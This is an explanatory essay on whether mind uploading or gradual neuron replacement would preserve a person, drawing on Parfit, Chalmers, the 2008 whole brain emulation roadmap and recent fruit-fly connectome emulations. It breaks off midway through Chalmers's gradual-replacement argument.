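# Uploading, gradual replacement and personal identity: continuation or succession?

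## What are uploading and gradual replacement, and how close are they?

Uploading is the transfer of a mind from a biological brain to a computer. Nobody has yet done it with a person or any other animal. Philosophers and futurists discuss two main ways it might happen. In scan-and-copy uploading, technicians scan a brain and run a computer model built from the scan. In gradual replacement, they swap the parts of a working brain for artificial equivalents, a few at a time, until nothing biological remains. Both raise the question of whether people who move into computers live on there or are replaced by other beings. Uploading is continuation if the being in the computer is the original person, or at least a surviving continuer of that person. It is succession if the original is gone and the being in the computer is somebody new, perhaps very like the original.

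### Three procedures

The philosopher David Chalmers describes concrete forms of three procedures in *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 article "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis".

In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain and slice through it layer by layer, which destroys it. As they go, they record where the neurons and other relevant components are and how they connect. They then load this record into a computer model that accurately simulates how neurons behave, and run the model. Many people expect this form of uploading to become feasible first.

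The most familiar version of gradual replacement uses devices small enough to attach to single neurons. A device enters the brain, attaches to a neuron, and learns to reproduce its behaviour and connections. Once the imitation is good enough, the device replaces the neuron. It may leave the neuron's receptors and effectors in place and send the processing between them to a computer by radio. The device then moves on to other neurons until all of them have been replaced by an emulation. Chalmers calls this nanotransfer. It might take hours or years, and the person need not notice it if each replacement works perfectly.

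Nondestructive uploading leaves the original brain intact, so afterwards there are two candidates for being the person. Nanotransfer might in principle work this way too, but a more attractive tool would be a scanner outside the skull, like functional magnetic resonance imaging but sharp enough to record individual neurons and synapses at work. Chalmers saw no near-term prospect of such a scanner, and there is still none. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), noninvasive methods cannot resolve single neurons or single spikes (the electrical pulses by which neurons signal).

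If one of these procedures worked perfectly, every artificial part would stand in the same causal relations as the part it copies, and the result would be what Chalmers calls a functional isomorph of the original brain. Two questions would remain, whether the isomorph is conscious and whether it is the same person. Chalmers defends the view that it is conscious with an argument from gradual replacement.

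Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule to show that the second question is a real one. The two are qualitatively identical, because they have all the same qualities, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two people. If somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. Being organised exactly like someone is therefore not enough to be that person, so a procedure that preserves a brain's organisation might still fail to preserve the person.

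Theories of personal identity disagree about what else is required for a person to survive. Biological theories hold that a person survives as long as a brain or a living organism stays intact. Psychological theories hold that a person survives as long as memories and other mental states continue in the right way, each causing later ones (the philosopher Derek Parfit's "relation R" is one example). On the further-fact view, being the same person is a fact beyond physical and psychological continuity, such as the persistence of a soul.

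### The 2008 roadmap

The standard work on the engineering of uploading is *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report by two Oxford researchers, Sandberg and Bostrom. It grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology. By design, the workshop did not cover theory of mind, identity or ethics.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causal process behind them. In their formal version, a brain has a state x that changes with its input I according to the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A model with its own state X and rule F simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain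 if F is also the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one translation between the states.

Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences between the model and the original grow until the two diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then behave in a way the brain might have, though not necessarily as it would have.

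Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood event that the diary omits, the model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

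The roadmap depends on scale separation, the assumption that there is a level of detail between the atom and the whole brain below which finer details don't affect what happens above. Computers have such a level, since one can reproduce a computer's logic and ignore the currents in its circuits, but turbulent fluids do not. Whether brains have one is an empirical question. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes influence a sensory decision, which is some evidence that they do not. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains have no such level.

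They grade success on the following scale.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1a, 1b | An inventory of the brain's parts; a complete three-dimensional scan |
| 2 | A database that combines the two |
| 3 | A running model with basic brain activity typical of the species, such as sleep or waking |
| 4 | The full range of human behaviour and learning |
| 5 | Activity characteristic of one particular brain |
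| 6a | The ability to fill a social role, such as a job |
| 6b | Conscious experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| 6c | Continuation of the original mind |

A level 4 emulation would behave and learn as humans do without being a model of anyone in particular. A level 5 emulation would model a specific individual. Its activity must resemble that of the original brain more than that of any other, and it must keep most of the original's memories and skills. Observers could test for this. If the subject were a pet, for example, its owner should be able to recognise the emulation.

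No such test exists for level 6b, which requires that the emulation have experiences, or for level 6c, which requires that it be numerically the same person or else a surviving continuer. As a mark of 6c, Sandberg and Bostrom say that the person about to be emulated could rationally care about the emulation's future as their own. They call all three parts of level 6 poorly understood, include them for their philosophical interest, and examine only levels 1 to 5. They therefore do not argue that anyone survives uploading, although people sometimes cite the roadmap as if they did. They even hint that a person might not survive, remarking that an exact material copy of a brain would seem to meet every criterion, with the possible exception of 6c.

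### The state of brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure, and running a model. All three have advanced a good deal since 2008, mostly in small animals.

Mapping has advanced furthest. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, showing individual synapses in the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The cost per reconstructed neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mammalian brains are much less completely mapped. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human sample is about the same size, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain would take up at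 least two zettabytes (two trillion gigabytes).

Recording the brain's activity lags behind mapping its structure. No team has captured single spikes from more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. This matters particularly for the slice-and-scan procedure. A preserved brain doesn't change during scanning, however long that takes, so mapping a human brain looks hard but not impossible in principle. But its activity has already stopped, and nobody yet knows how to work out from structure alone how each neuron behaved. Large computing clusters have run networks of simplified neurons approaching the human brain in size, but because there is no human connectome, their wiring isn't copied from any person's brain.

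Emulation of the fruit fly has attracted the most attention. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly in a virtual body, and explained how it works in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections, which an earlier team took from the connectome of an adult fly. The software exchanges signals between the brain and body every 15 milliseconds. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, and then feeds.

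Eon Systems explains that much of this behaviour does not come from the brain model. The walking comes from separate controllers that engineers trained to imitate real flies. The brain model steers them through a small set of output neurons, whereas a real fly has over a thousand neurons that carry commands down from the brain. Signals from the eyes barely affect what the virtual fly does. Plasticity, learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

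A newer experiment gives a better idea of what wiring can do by itself. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, built a network of 172,433 neurons from one female fly and ran it without training, using a published model's parameters unchanged. Fixed rules linked the network to a virtual body, which reached 95 percent of the odour sources in nine arenas. The particular pattern of connections evidently matters a great deal, because the figure dropped to 18 percent when the team shuffled which neurons connected to which while keeping each neuron's number of connections. The figure was 2 percent when they replayed the same leg commands with the senses switched off.

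Minnick and colleagues also got their simulated fly to learn by adding a rule by which dopamine weakens certain synapses. After training, the fly turned away from an odour it had previously approached. But with the wiring as read, any odour set off about 68 percent of the cells that encode smells for learning, against 5 to 10 percent in a living fly, so the model could hardly tell one smell from another. The learning became specific to a particular odour only after the team cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15 percent of its original value.

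None of this amounts to an uploaded fly. In September, after a wave of online demonstrations in which fly connectomes appeared to play video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". He explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, nor the electrical properties of the neurons themselves. Flies are also a favourable case, because their brains differ little from one animal to the next and wiring accounts for much of their behaviour, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. Fruit flies in general find food and groom, so reproducing these behaviours is a step towards levels 3 and 4 of the roadmap's scale, as applied to flies, but is little evidence of progress towards level 5, where the model has to match one individual.

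No existing device can learn a neuron's behaviour and take over from it. The research closest to gradual replacement uses living tissue, and its best-known advocate is the neuroscientist Jean Hébert. Fight Aging!'s *Towards Progressive Replacement of the Aging Neocortex* summarises the reasoning, which starts from brain tumours. When damage spreads slowly enough, the neocortex (the brain's outer part, which handles perception, movement and decisions) can shift functions to new networks, so surgeons might be able to replace old tissue with young tissue bit by bit.

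Hébert's group has tried a first step in mice. Quezada, Ward and colleagues (2023), in *An In Vivo Platform for Rebuilding Functional Neocortical Tissue*, removed a cylinder of cortex, about a millimetre across, from adult mice and filled the hole with fetal mouse cells in a gel. Blood vessels ran throughout the graft within a week. Within a month the new neurons were electrically active, and they responded to images on a screen. The graft had too few upper-layer neurons and fewer synapses than normal cortex, and it remained unclear whether grafted neurons can encode useful behaviour.

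Hébert now manages a US government programme with the same general aim. According to ARPA-H's *FRONT program selects performer team*, the programme will run for five years and try to regrow neocortex after strokes and injuries. Hébert says no existing technology can do this. The approach only partly resembles nanotransfer, because Chalmers's device copies a neuron before replacing it, while a graft of young cells copies nothing from the tissue it replaces. Any memories or skills would have to move elsewhere in the brain beforehand, or the patient would have to acquire them again.

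### Mandelbaum's objection

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, in *Everything and More* (2022), doubts that copying a connectome would copy a mind. A wiring diagram omits serotonin, dopamine and the many other chemicals that change how neurons work, as well as hormones from the rest of the body. In the worm *C. elegans*, such chemicals act on every neuron and synapse, and can switch whole circuits on or off. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing any connections. A copy made from the wiring alone might therefore lack the original's temperament, and an energetic person might wake up as what Mandelbaum calls "a sickly sloth". The copy might also lack felt desires, and Mandelbaum suspects that a mind without them would have no reason to do anything.

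He presents defenders of emulation with a dilemma. Consciousness may depend on the specific biology of brains, in which case no computer model will have it. Or it may depend on function, but at a finer scale than the neuron. Emulation would then still be possible in principle, but it would lose much of its appeal, which was that it could copy a brain without having to understand or record everything in it. If the scale goes down to single molecules, he thinks emulation is out of reach even in the medium to long term.

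The 2008 roadmap weakens the second half of the dilemma. Sandberg and Bostrom never supposed that wiring alone would be enough. Most participants in their workshop expected an emulation to need at least the firing properties of neurons, and possibly the electrical state of their membranes and the concentrations of neurotransmitters. A couple thought that early emulations might also need the state and arrangement of proteins. That level of detail is finer than the neuron but still far coarser than a molecule-by-molecule copy. Mandelbaum moves rather quickly from needing detail below the neuron to needing a copy of every molecule.

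Mandelbaum's point does apply to existing models. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these still largely leave out the chemicals he lists, and researchers do not know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Mandelbaum also makes the smaller point that connectomes omit the direct electrical links between neurons. This omission mattered in the untrained fly network, where the command to take off and escape failed to reach its motor neuron until Minnick and colleagues added such a link by hand.

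Extra detail cannot help with the other half of the dilemma, because if consciousness requires living neurons, even a perfect model of every molecule would lack it. Mandelbaum claims only that this theory remains a serious contender, not that it is true. Chalmers finds it unpersuasive. He argues that nobody can explain how neurons produce consciousness either, and that no known difference in principle favours them over silicon.

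## Would a scanned and copied person survive?

Even if an upload is conscious and has all the scanned person's memories and character, it might be somebody new. Philosophers have mostly argued about this through a similar case, the teletransporter, which Parfit (1984) discusses at length in *Reasons and Persons*.

### The teletransporter and the branch line

Parfit imagines entering a cubicle on Earth and pressing a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the state of all his cells, then beams the record to Mars. A machine there builds an exact copy out of new matter. The copy, which Parfit calls his Replica, believes that he is Parfit and seems to remember pressing the button. Some people regard this as a fast way to travel. Others think that Parfit dies and that someone exactly like him starts to live on Mars.

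The Replica has an ordinary human body, whereas an upload shares only the functional organisation of the original brain. But Chalmers argues that the two cases raise closely related questions once we grant that uploads are conscious.

In Parfit's second version, the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner copies him without destroying his brain and body, but it damages his heart. He learns that he will die within days, and talks by two-way television to his Replica, who promises to look after Parfit's family and finish his book. The two seem clearly to be different people, because if Parfit pinches himself, the Replica feels nothing. Parfit nevertheless thinks that having a Replica is about as good as surviving, and that it is a natural mistake to see his prospects as almost as bad as ordinary death.

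Parfit's reasons depend on a precise account of the links within a mental life. Two people, or one person at two times, are psychologically connected if there are direct links between them, such as a memory of an earlier experience, an intention that somebody later carries out, or a belief or desire that persists. Connectedness comes in degrees. He calls it strong if the number of direct links over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

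Strong connectedness cannot be what makes someone the same person over time. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C. But a woman of fifty may have been strongly connected each day to herself the day before, without now being strongly connected to herself at thirty. Parfit therefore adds psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Relation R is connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause.

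### Why Parfit thinks identity is not what matters

Parfit's main argument is based on fission, a case in which one person is followed by two. He starts with simpler operations. If surgeons moved his whole brain into his identical twin's body, he would wake up in that body. People also survive strokes and injuries that disable one hemisphere of the brain. He would therefore survive if surgeons transplanted one hemisphere and destroyed the other.

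Suppose he is one of triplets, his brothers' brains are beyond repair, and surgeons successfully transplant half of his brain into each brother. Two people wake up with his character and apparent memories. He cannot be identical to both, because they are two people, who might live far apart and fail to recognise each other years later. Nothing could make him one rather than the other, since the halves are exactly alike. Parfit concludes that he is best described as neither.

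Yet he would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, and his relation to each of them is the same as it would have been then. "How could a double success be a failure?" he asks. He compares dreading division to believing that a drug that doubles your remaining years would kill you. The only difference is that after division the extra years run side by side. Since Parfit would lose his identity but nothing else of importance, identity cannot be what matters.

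Parfit expresses this as PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity and U is the fact that relation R holds uniquely, between one present person and only one future person. If Parfit had a second successor, U would no longer hold, but his relation to the first successor would be unchanged. If the intrinsic nature of that relation matters most, almost all the value of identity comes from R.

The operation will probably never be possible, because surgeons could not divide the lower brain without damaging it. But Parfit replies that the most troubling feature of the case, one consciousness dividing into two streams, has already occurred in patients whose brain hemispheres were disconnected.

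Parfit's argument depends more on his claim that a person's existence just involves a brain, a body and a series of related events. If people had souls, a soul might go with one half of the brain and not the other, and it would make sense to care which. Parfit finds no evidence for souls. He thinks that without them, "Which of the two will be me?" is an empty question, like asking whether a club that stopped meeting is the same as a similar club that some of its members founded later. Someone who knows who met, when, and under what rules already knows everything there is to know about the clubs.

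Chalmers raises a difficulty for this position in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He suggests that people ordinarily care about memory and continuity because they take these to be signs of some deeper kind of survival. If there is no deeper kind, it is unclear why R should give anyone a special reason for concern. He leans towards the more extreme view that concern for one's own future has no rational basis, though he cannot give up that concern. Parfit's argument may therefore undermine the importance of identity without showing that R matters.

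### From dividing a brain to copying one

Fission does not show that a copy would preserve what matters. Each of Parfit's successors has half of his living brain, while a Replica or an upload has none of it. Parfit (1993) later stressed that the fission argument neither needs nor supports the claim that R may have any cause. Someone could accept everything he says about fission and still hold, as the philosopher Peter Unger does, that what matters is the survival of enough of the brain.

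Parfit has a separate argument for copying. He says the brain matters more than a kidney or a heart, which surgeons can replace without any threat to survival, because it carries relation R. If that is the only reason, an exact duplicate that carries R equally well should be good enough. He compares the duplicate to artificial eyes that give blind people the same visual experiences as natural ones. Nobody would reject such eyes merely because they were an abnormal cause of sight. He says wanting to keep one's original brain is like wanting to keep one's original wedding ring instead of an identical one. Caring a little is not irrational, but caring a great deal would be.

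The comparison with eyes is less persuasive than the argument from fission. People value eyes as a means of seeing, so a substitute that gives sight gives them all they want. But Parfit and Unger disagree about whether a brain is likewise only a means to relation R. Parfit admits that he might feel afraid before pressing the green button, as he would when looking down from the top of a skyscraper, though he thinks both fears are irrational. He also accepts a less cheerful way of putting his conclusion, which is that ordinary survival is little better than being destroyed and having a Replica.

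The Branch-Line Case is harder still for Parfit. The Replica is continuous with Parfit as he was when he pressed the button, but not with the man who is now dying. Parfit compares this to taking a sleeping pill that wipes out memories of the half hour before sleep. He will not remember what he thought in that half hour, so he must leave himself a note of any decision he makes. Few people would regard falling asleep after taking such a pill as death.

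Parfit accepts that the comparison works only for short overlaps. If a Replica had already lived its own life for forty years when the original died, this would be better for the original than ordinary death but not nearly as good as survival. Someone who makes a nondestructive upload in youth and dies in old age would therefore get much less from it than someone who makes one a few days before death.

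### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers turns the Branch-Line Case into an argument against uploading. Suppose that technicians upload Dave without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave, who has the original brain and body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. We naturally think that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's possessions and friends. The argument runs as follows.

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
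2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, then DigiDave is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an optimist must reject one of them. Closest-continuer theorists reject premise 2. They hold that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them, provided the relation is close enough. BioDave is the closest continuer while he exists. If the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is the closest continuer, so he is Dave.

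If identity requires a unique successor, a person's survival depends on what happens to somebody else. Parfit shows how odd the result can be by imagining that the scanner sends his record to both Mars and Io, a moon of Jupiter. He wakes up on Mars. If scientists on Io later use the record to make a second Replica, the requirement implies that Parfit ceases to exist at that moment and a new person takes over his body on Mars, without anyone there noticing.

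The philosopher Bernard Williams thinks cases like this show that no one could survive by being copied. He holds that whether a future person is me must depend only on the relation between us, and not on a trivial fact. If two Replicas exist, they cannot both be me, and since machines made them in the same way, neither is. But my relation to the first is the same whether or not the second exists, so a single Replica is not me either.

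Theories based on the brain also have trouble meeting Williams's requirements. Suppose surgeons have transplanted half of Parfit's brain into one brother and are carrying the other half down a corridor. On these theories, Parfit survives in the first brother if they drop the second half, but not if they transplant it successfully. Requiring more than half of the brain to survive would avoid this, but then a few cells would make the difference between life and death. Parfit concludes that no plausible criterion of identity meets both requirements. He thinks relation R meets the corresponding requirements for what matters, because whether R holds between a person and one successor does not depend on whether there is a second.

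Another response is to reject premise 1 and say that DigiDave is Dave even when BioDave survives. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so he must be Dave too, which makes BioDave and DigiDave the same person. That is hard to accept when the two have different bodies and increasingly different thoughts.

The philosopher David Lewis offers a way to avoid this result. As Parfit reports it, Lewis holds that fission involves two people from the start, who share their early stages as two roads may share a stretch of tarmac. Applied to uploading, this would mean that two people were in Dave's body before the scan, and that the number of people in a room today may depend on what technicians do tomorrow. Parfit calls the proposal elegant but thinks it distorts the concept of a person too much.

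Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply is to treat nondestructive uploading as fission. On this view, Dave is not identical to either successor, but he survives as both, and survival is what matters. The reply accepts premise 1 but denies that it is bad news. It leaves the awkward question of whether DigiDave has an equal right to Dave's house. The two successors also differ in a way that those in fission do not, since BioDave has all of the original brain and DigiDave has none of it. They are on a par only if it does not matter what carries relation R, so the reply depends on Parfit's argument about causes as well as his argument about fission.

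### The biological view

The philosopher Eric Olson holds that each of us is a biological animal. His best-known argument starts from the fact that there is a human animal wherever you are. It has a working brain, so it can presumably think. If you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers where you are, and you would have no way of knowing which one you were. It is simpler to suppose that you are the animal. On this view, an upload cannot be you, however well it seems to remember your life, because the scanner sends the computer information and not the animal itself.

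This view explains the Branch-Line Case easily. The man who walks out of the cubicle is Parfit because he is the same living organism, and events on Mars are irrelevant. The view fits less well with common beliefs about transplants. If surgeons moved your cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought and memory, into another body, most people would expect you to go with it. But if you are the whole organism, as this view holds, you would stay behind, without your memories or the ability to think.

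The philosopher Thomas Nagel avoids this result by holding that a person is essentially a brain. Parfit disagrees, but he considers what would follow if Nagel were right. He describes a "series-person", a series of brains linked by relation R, who survives replication even though each individual person does not. Parfit suggests that we could use "I" to refer to series-persons, and he names his own Phoenix Parfit. This would be little comfort to a person about to enter the scanner, since Parfit grants that on Nagel's view the machine would still kill that person.

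Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, tries to show that people do not really believe survival requires the same body. In one case, you will have a stroke tonight that damages your memory and intelligence. Aliens offer to replace you with a copy whose arteries are healthy, but only one of the two bodies can continue. Walker reports that most people he asked preferred that the copy survive, even though he found in an informal survey that most would refuse to use Parfit's teletransporter. In another case, scientists discover that aliens have secretly replaced everybody's body every night. Walker thinks hardly anyone would conclude that they were born this morning and had no children or qualifications.

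These cases show that people attach great importance to memory and character, but they are weaker evidence about identity. A person might prefer a healthy copy to a damaged self for the same reasons that a parent might choose a child's life over their own. Walker tries to exclude such motives by stipulating that the choice is purely selfish, but people who answer the question may not manage to set them aside. People who learned about the nightly replacements would also have good practical reasons to keep raising "their" children, whatever they concluded about who had existed yesterday.

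### The jump in space

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object to uploading on other grounds. A person might have a biological body in Australia at one moment and be an upload in the United States the next, without passing through the places in between. They argue that objects do not move like this.

Chalmers answers with the example of Yale University, which moved to New Haven in the early eighteenth century. He does not know exactly how it moved, but it could have done so by decree, changing location without travelling along a path. Databases can also move between machines this way. Corabi and Schneider might reply that people, unlike universities, are among the fundamental things in the world. But they intend their argument to work even if people are wholly material, and in that case, Chalmers says, people are not fundamental. If people were nonphysical souls instead,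 we would have little reason to expect them to obey the rules for physical movement.

The Yale example refutes the claim that no object can jump, but it is weaker evidence that a person can. A university is partly a creation of rules and decisions, so its officers can move it by announcing that it has moved. Nobody supposes that an official could move a person this way. A pessimist can therefore say that living things have to follow a continuous path even though institutions do not, without claiming that living things are fundamental.

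Corabi and Schneider think gradual replacement has the same problem. They say that however long the process takes, there must be a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and the functional isomorph comes into being. Chalmers replies that they misunderstand the procedure, in which the brain goes from wholly biological to 99 percent biological and 1 percent artificial, then to 98 and 2, and so on. A complete working system exists throughout, and if the person changes location at all, they do so one neuron at a time.

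They also argue that if gradual uploading preserves a continuous consciousness, it could preserve it in two places at once. Chalmers doubts this, because each new part has to work with the rest of the brain. A second set of parts that merely kept a record would not be integrated with the brain. If both sets did help run the brain, they would most naturally count as parts of a single system. That system might later split in two, but this would be another case of fission and would raise no new difficulty for uploading.

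### Books, paintings and people

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks Corabi and Schneider's reading was natural, because uploading normally means sending data from one thing to another. He compares it to faxing a sheet of paper, where one machine sends instructions and another uses them to print a duplicate. Since only information is sent, uploading could transfer a person only if the person were information.

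Information is abstract, in the sense that many physical objects can carry the same information at once. Goldwater gives the example of a novel, which survives the burning of its manuscript if other copies exist, whereas a painting is lost when its canvas burns, however good the reproductions. If people are like novels, every upload of a person has an equal claim to be that person, but if they are like paintings, uploading produces only reproductions. Goldwater argues that people are particular things, like paintings, on all the main theories of identity, including the psychological theory, which seems most favorable to uploading.

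One might reply that a person is a material thing that can move from one material to another, as a letter might move from paper to a radio signal. Goldwater answers that such a letter would have to become invisible and nearly weightless, and would be in two places at once if the sender kept the original page. He finds it more natural to call the letter abstract and say that each page or signal carries it.

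His argument concerns only identity, and he explicitly sets aside Parfit's view that something else matters. An optimist who relies on the fission reply already accepts that DigiDave may not be Dave, so the argument gives them no reason to change their mind.

Walker accepts something close to the comparison with novels. He uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between types and tokens. A page may contain twenty tokens of the word "the", but they all belong to one type. Shakespeare's own manuscript of *Hamlet*, a token, is lost, while the play, a type, survives. Walker holds that a person is likewise both a token, which lasts as long as a particular body, and a type, which lasts as long as something has the right psychology. On this view, destructive uploading destroys the token and preserves the type. He thinks losing the token could be worth it for a much longer life, backup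 copies and enhanced abilities.

This explains why people hesitate to enter the teletransporter, since they would be giving up a token just to avoid three weeks on a spaceship. But Walker concedes most of the pessimist's case, because he agrees that the particular individual who enters the scanner ceases to exist. His optimism depends on whether people should care about the type as they now care about themselves. If a thousand copies of someone were running and 999 were about to be destroyed, the type would be in no danger, but each of the 999 would have reason to be afraid.

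Williams worries about what would happen to love if a machine made many copies of a woman called Mary Smith. Loving her as a type would be like loving an opera, where a poor local performance is better than none. Parfit agrees that this kind of love would be disturbing, but denies that someone who loves a Replica must love only a type. Olson objects that people cannot be abstract things, because abstract things cannot act or change. Goldwater replies on the optimist's behalf that a composer can revise a symphony, and that an abstract person could act through whatever body carries them. He does not claim that this is enough to make the view plausible.

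### How opinion divides

Chalmers reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teletransportation, and 31 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. Answers varied greatly with respondents' theories of identity.

| Theory of identity | Share of all respondents | Said survival | Said death |
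|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |

The 2020 survey, unlike the 2009 one, asked about uploading, describing a case in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. About 27 percent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards survival, and 54 percent towards death. Not all of the survey's 1,785 respondents answered this question. The result does not measure views about identity alone, because a philosopher who thinks that no computer could be conscious would have reason to answer "death" whatever their theory of identity.

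## Does replacing the brain gradually make a difference?

Gradual replacement avoids what troubles people most about scanning, because the brain keeps working throughout and there is no obvious moment when one being stops and another starts. Chalmers uses gradual replacement to argue that an upload would be conscious and that it would be the original person. The argument about identity depends on the one about consciousness, because a procedure that slowly extinguished someone's experience would hardly count as survival.

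### What happens to consciousness?

Chalmers (1995) argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* that a silicon system with the same organisation as his brain, neuron for neuron, would be conscious. ("Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) Suppose that such a system, which he calls Robot, experienced nothing. Surgeons could gradually turn him into something like Robot by replacing his neurons with chips that respond to every input as the neurons did. His behaviour would never change, but his consciousness would have to vanish along the way, either suddenly or by fading. If neither is believable, his consciousness must persist throughout, and Robot must be conscious too.

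Sudden loss would mean that replacing a single neuron with a chip could switch off a whole field of experience, and that putting the neuron back would restore it. If the loss came when a larger piece of brain was replaced, surgeons could divide that step into ten smaller ones, and the same question would arise again. Eventually, either experience fades gradually or its presence depends on one neuron, or even a few molecules. Chalmers points out that when small causes have large effects in nature, intermediate causes have intermediate effects. A sudden loss of consciousness would require a kind of jump not found in any known fundamental law.

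Chalmers argues against fading by imagining Joe, a half-replaced system at a noisy basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains of a throbbing headache. If his experience has faded, he sees only a tepid pink and feels only a mild twinge. He would then be wrong about nearly everything he experiences and could never find out, although he reasons as well as anyone. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but unlike Joe, they have a damaged ability to form beliefs. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but their behaviour changes with it. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that rational people are roughly right about their experiences, and therefore that Joe's have not faded.

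This shows at most that Robot has some experience, which might be quite unlike a human's. Perhaps it sees blue where Chalmers sees red. In that case, if surgeons replaced his brain a tenth at a time, at least one step would substantially change his experience. They could install the silicon version of that tenth as a backup, with a switch between the two circuits. Flipping the switch back and forth would make the colours "dance" before his eyes, yet he would notice nothing, because his brain's organisation would be the same either way. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than fading.

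### Could experience drain away unnoticed?

The philosopher John Searle thinks a person might notice the loss but be unable to say so. He imagines a patient who loses his sight as chips replace parts of his brain. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that there is nowhere in the brain for the patient's horror to occur. The remaining neurons are doing what they would have done anyway, and surely Searle does not think the chips feel horror. Chalmers argues that the story makes sense only if beliefs can be independent of everything that happens in the brain.

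That answers Searle, whose patient notices the change, but a sceptic could accept that Joe is mistaken. Anyone who thinks Robot is unconscious already believes that a system can describe experiences it does not have. They may see no reason to trust the same words from a half-silicon brain. Our evidence that people are usually right about their own experiences comes entirely from people with ordinary brains.

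Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, accept that experience would fade as neurons were replaced. They reject the view that everything is ultimately physical and defend what they call biological idealism, which holds that experience is fundamental and that a living body is what an individual mind looks like from outside. In their view, an individual exists only where there is autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces its own parts and boundary. A chip can copy a neuron's signals without taking part in this process, so they conclude that each replacement removes a little of the subject. They suggest that the person's thoughts might come to feel mechanical or foreign, until experience stopped and left a machine that talked as before.

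As partial evidence, Bekkers and Ciaunica point to people with artificial limbs. Most amputees feel a phantom limb, and one user compared wearing a prosthesis to "fitting a dead thing to your live body". But existing artificial limbs are not functionally equivalent to natural ones, because they do not send the brain all the same signals. Users can also say that their prostheses feel foreign, whereas the person with the silicon brain could not report any such feeling. Bekkers and Ciaunica say it would count against their view if a person's behaviour and reports stayed the same after full replacement. But they also predict that behaviour would stay the same, and reports are a kind of behaviour, so an outside observer could not distinguish their prediction from Chalmers's.

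Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, questions whether a chip could do a neuron's job at all. Mortal computation relies on settings that have adapted to the quirks of one piece of hardware, so it can't be moved to another computer as an ordinary program can, and it ends when its hardware fails. Wang thinks consciousness is like this, because it needs a constant flow of energy, always belongs to one particular subject, and decays with the body. How a neuron works depends on its own chemistry and on the blood vessels and supporting cells around it. A chip might match its electrical signals for a while, but Wang doubts that the chip could keep regulating itself as a neuron does.

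If Wang is right about chips, the fading qualia argument survives but doesn't help anyone who wants to upload. The argument concerns only systems that share the brain's organisation, and Chalmers grants that silicon would be irrelevant to it if it could not duplicate what neurons do. Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* notes that the conclusion is compatible with laws of nature that allow only neurons and similar materials to have the organisation that consciousness requires.

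### One percent a month

Suppose the chips do work and consciousness persists. Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain with silicon circuits each month, so that after 100 months none of the biological brain is left. Dave₀ is Dave before the first operation, and Daveₙ is the system after n months.

1. For every n below 100, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If that is so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
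3. Therefore, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.

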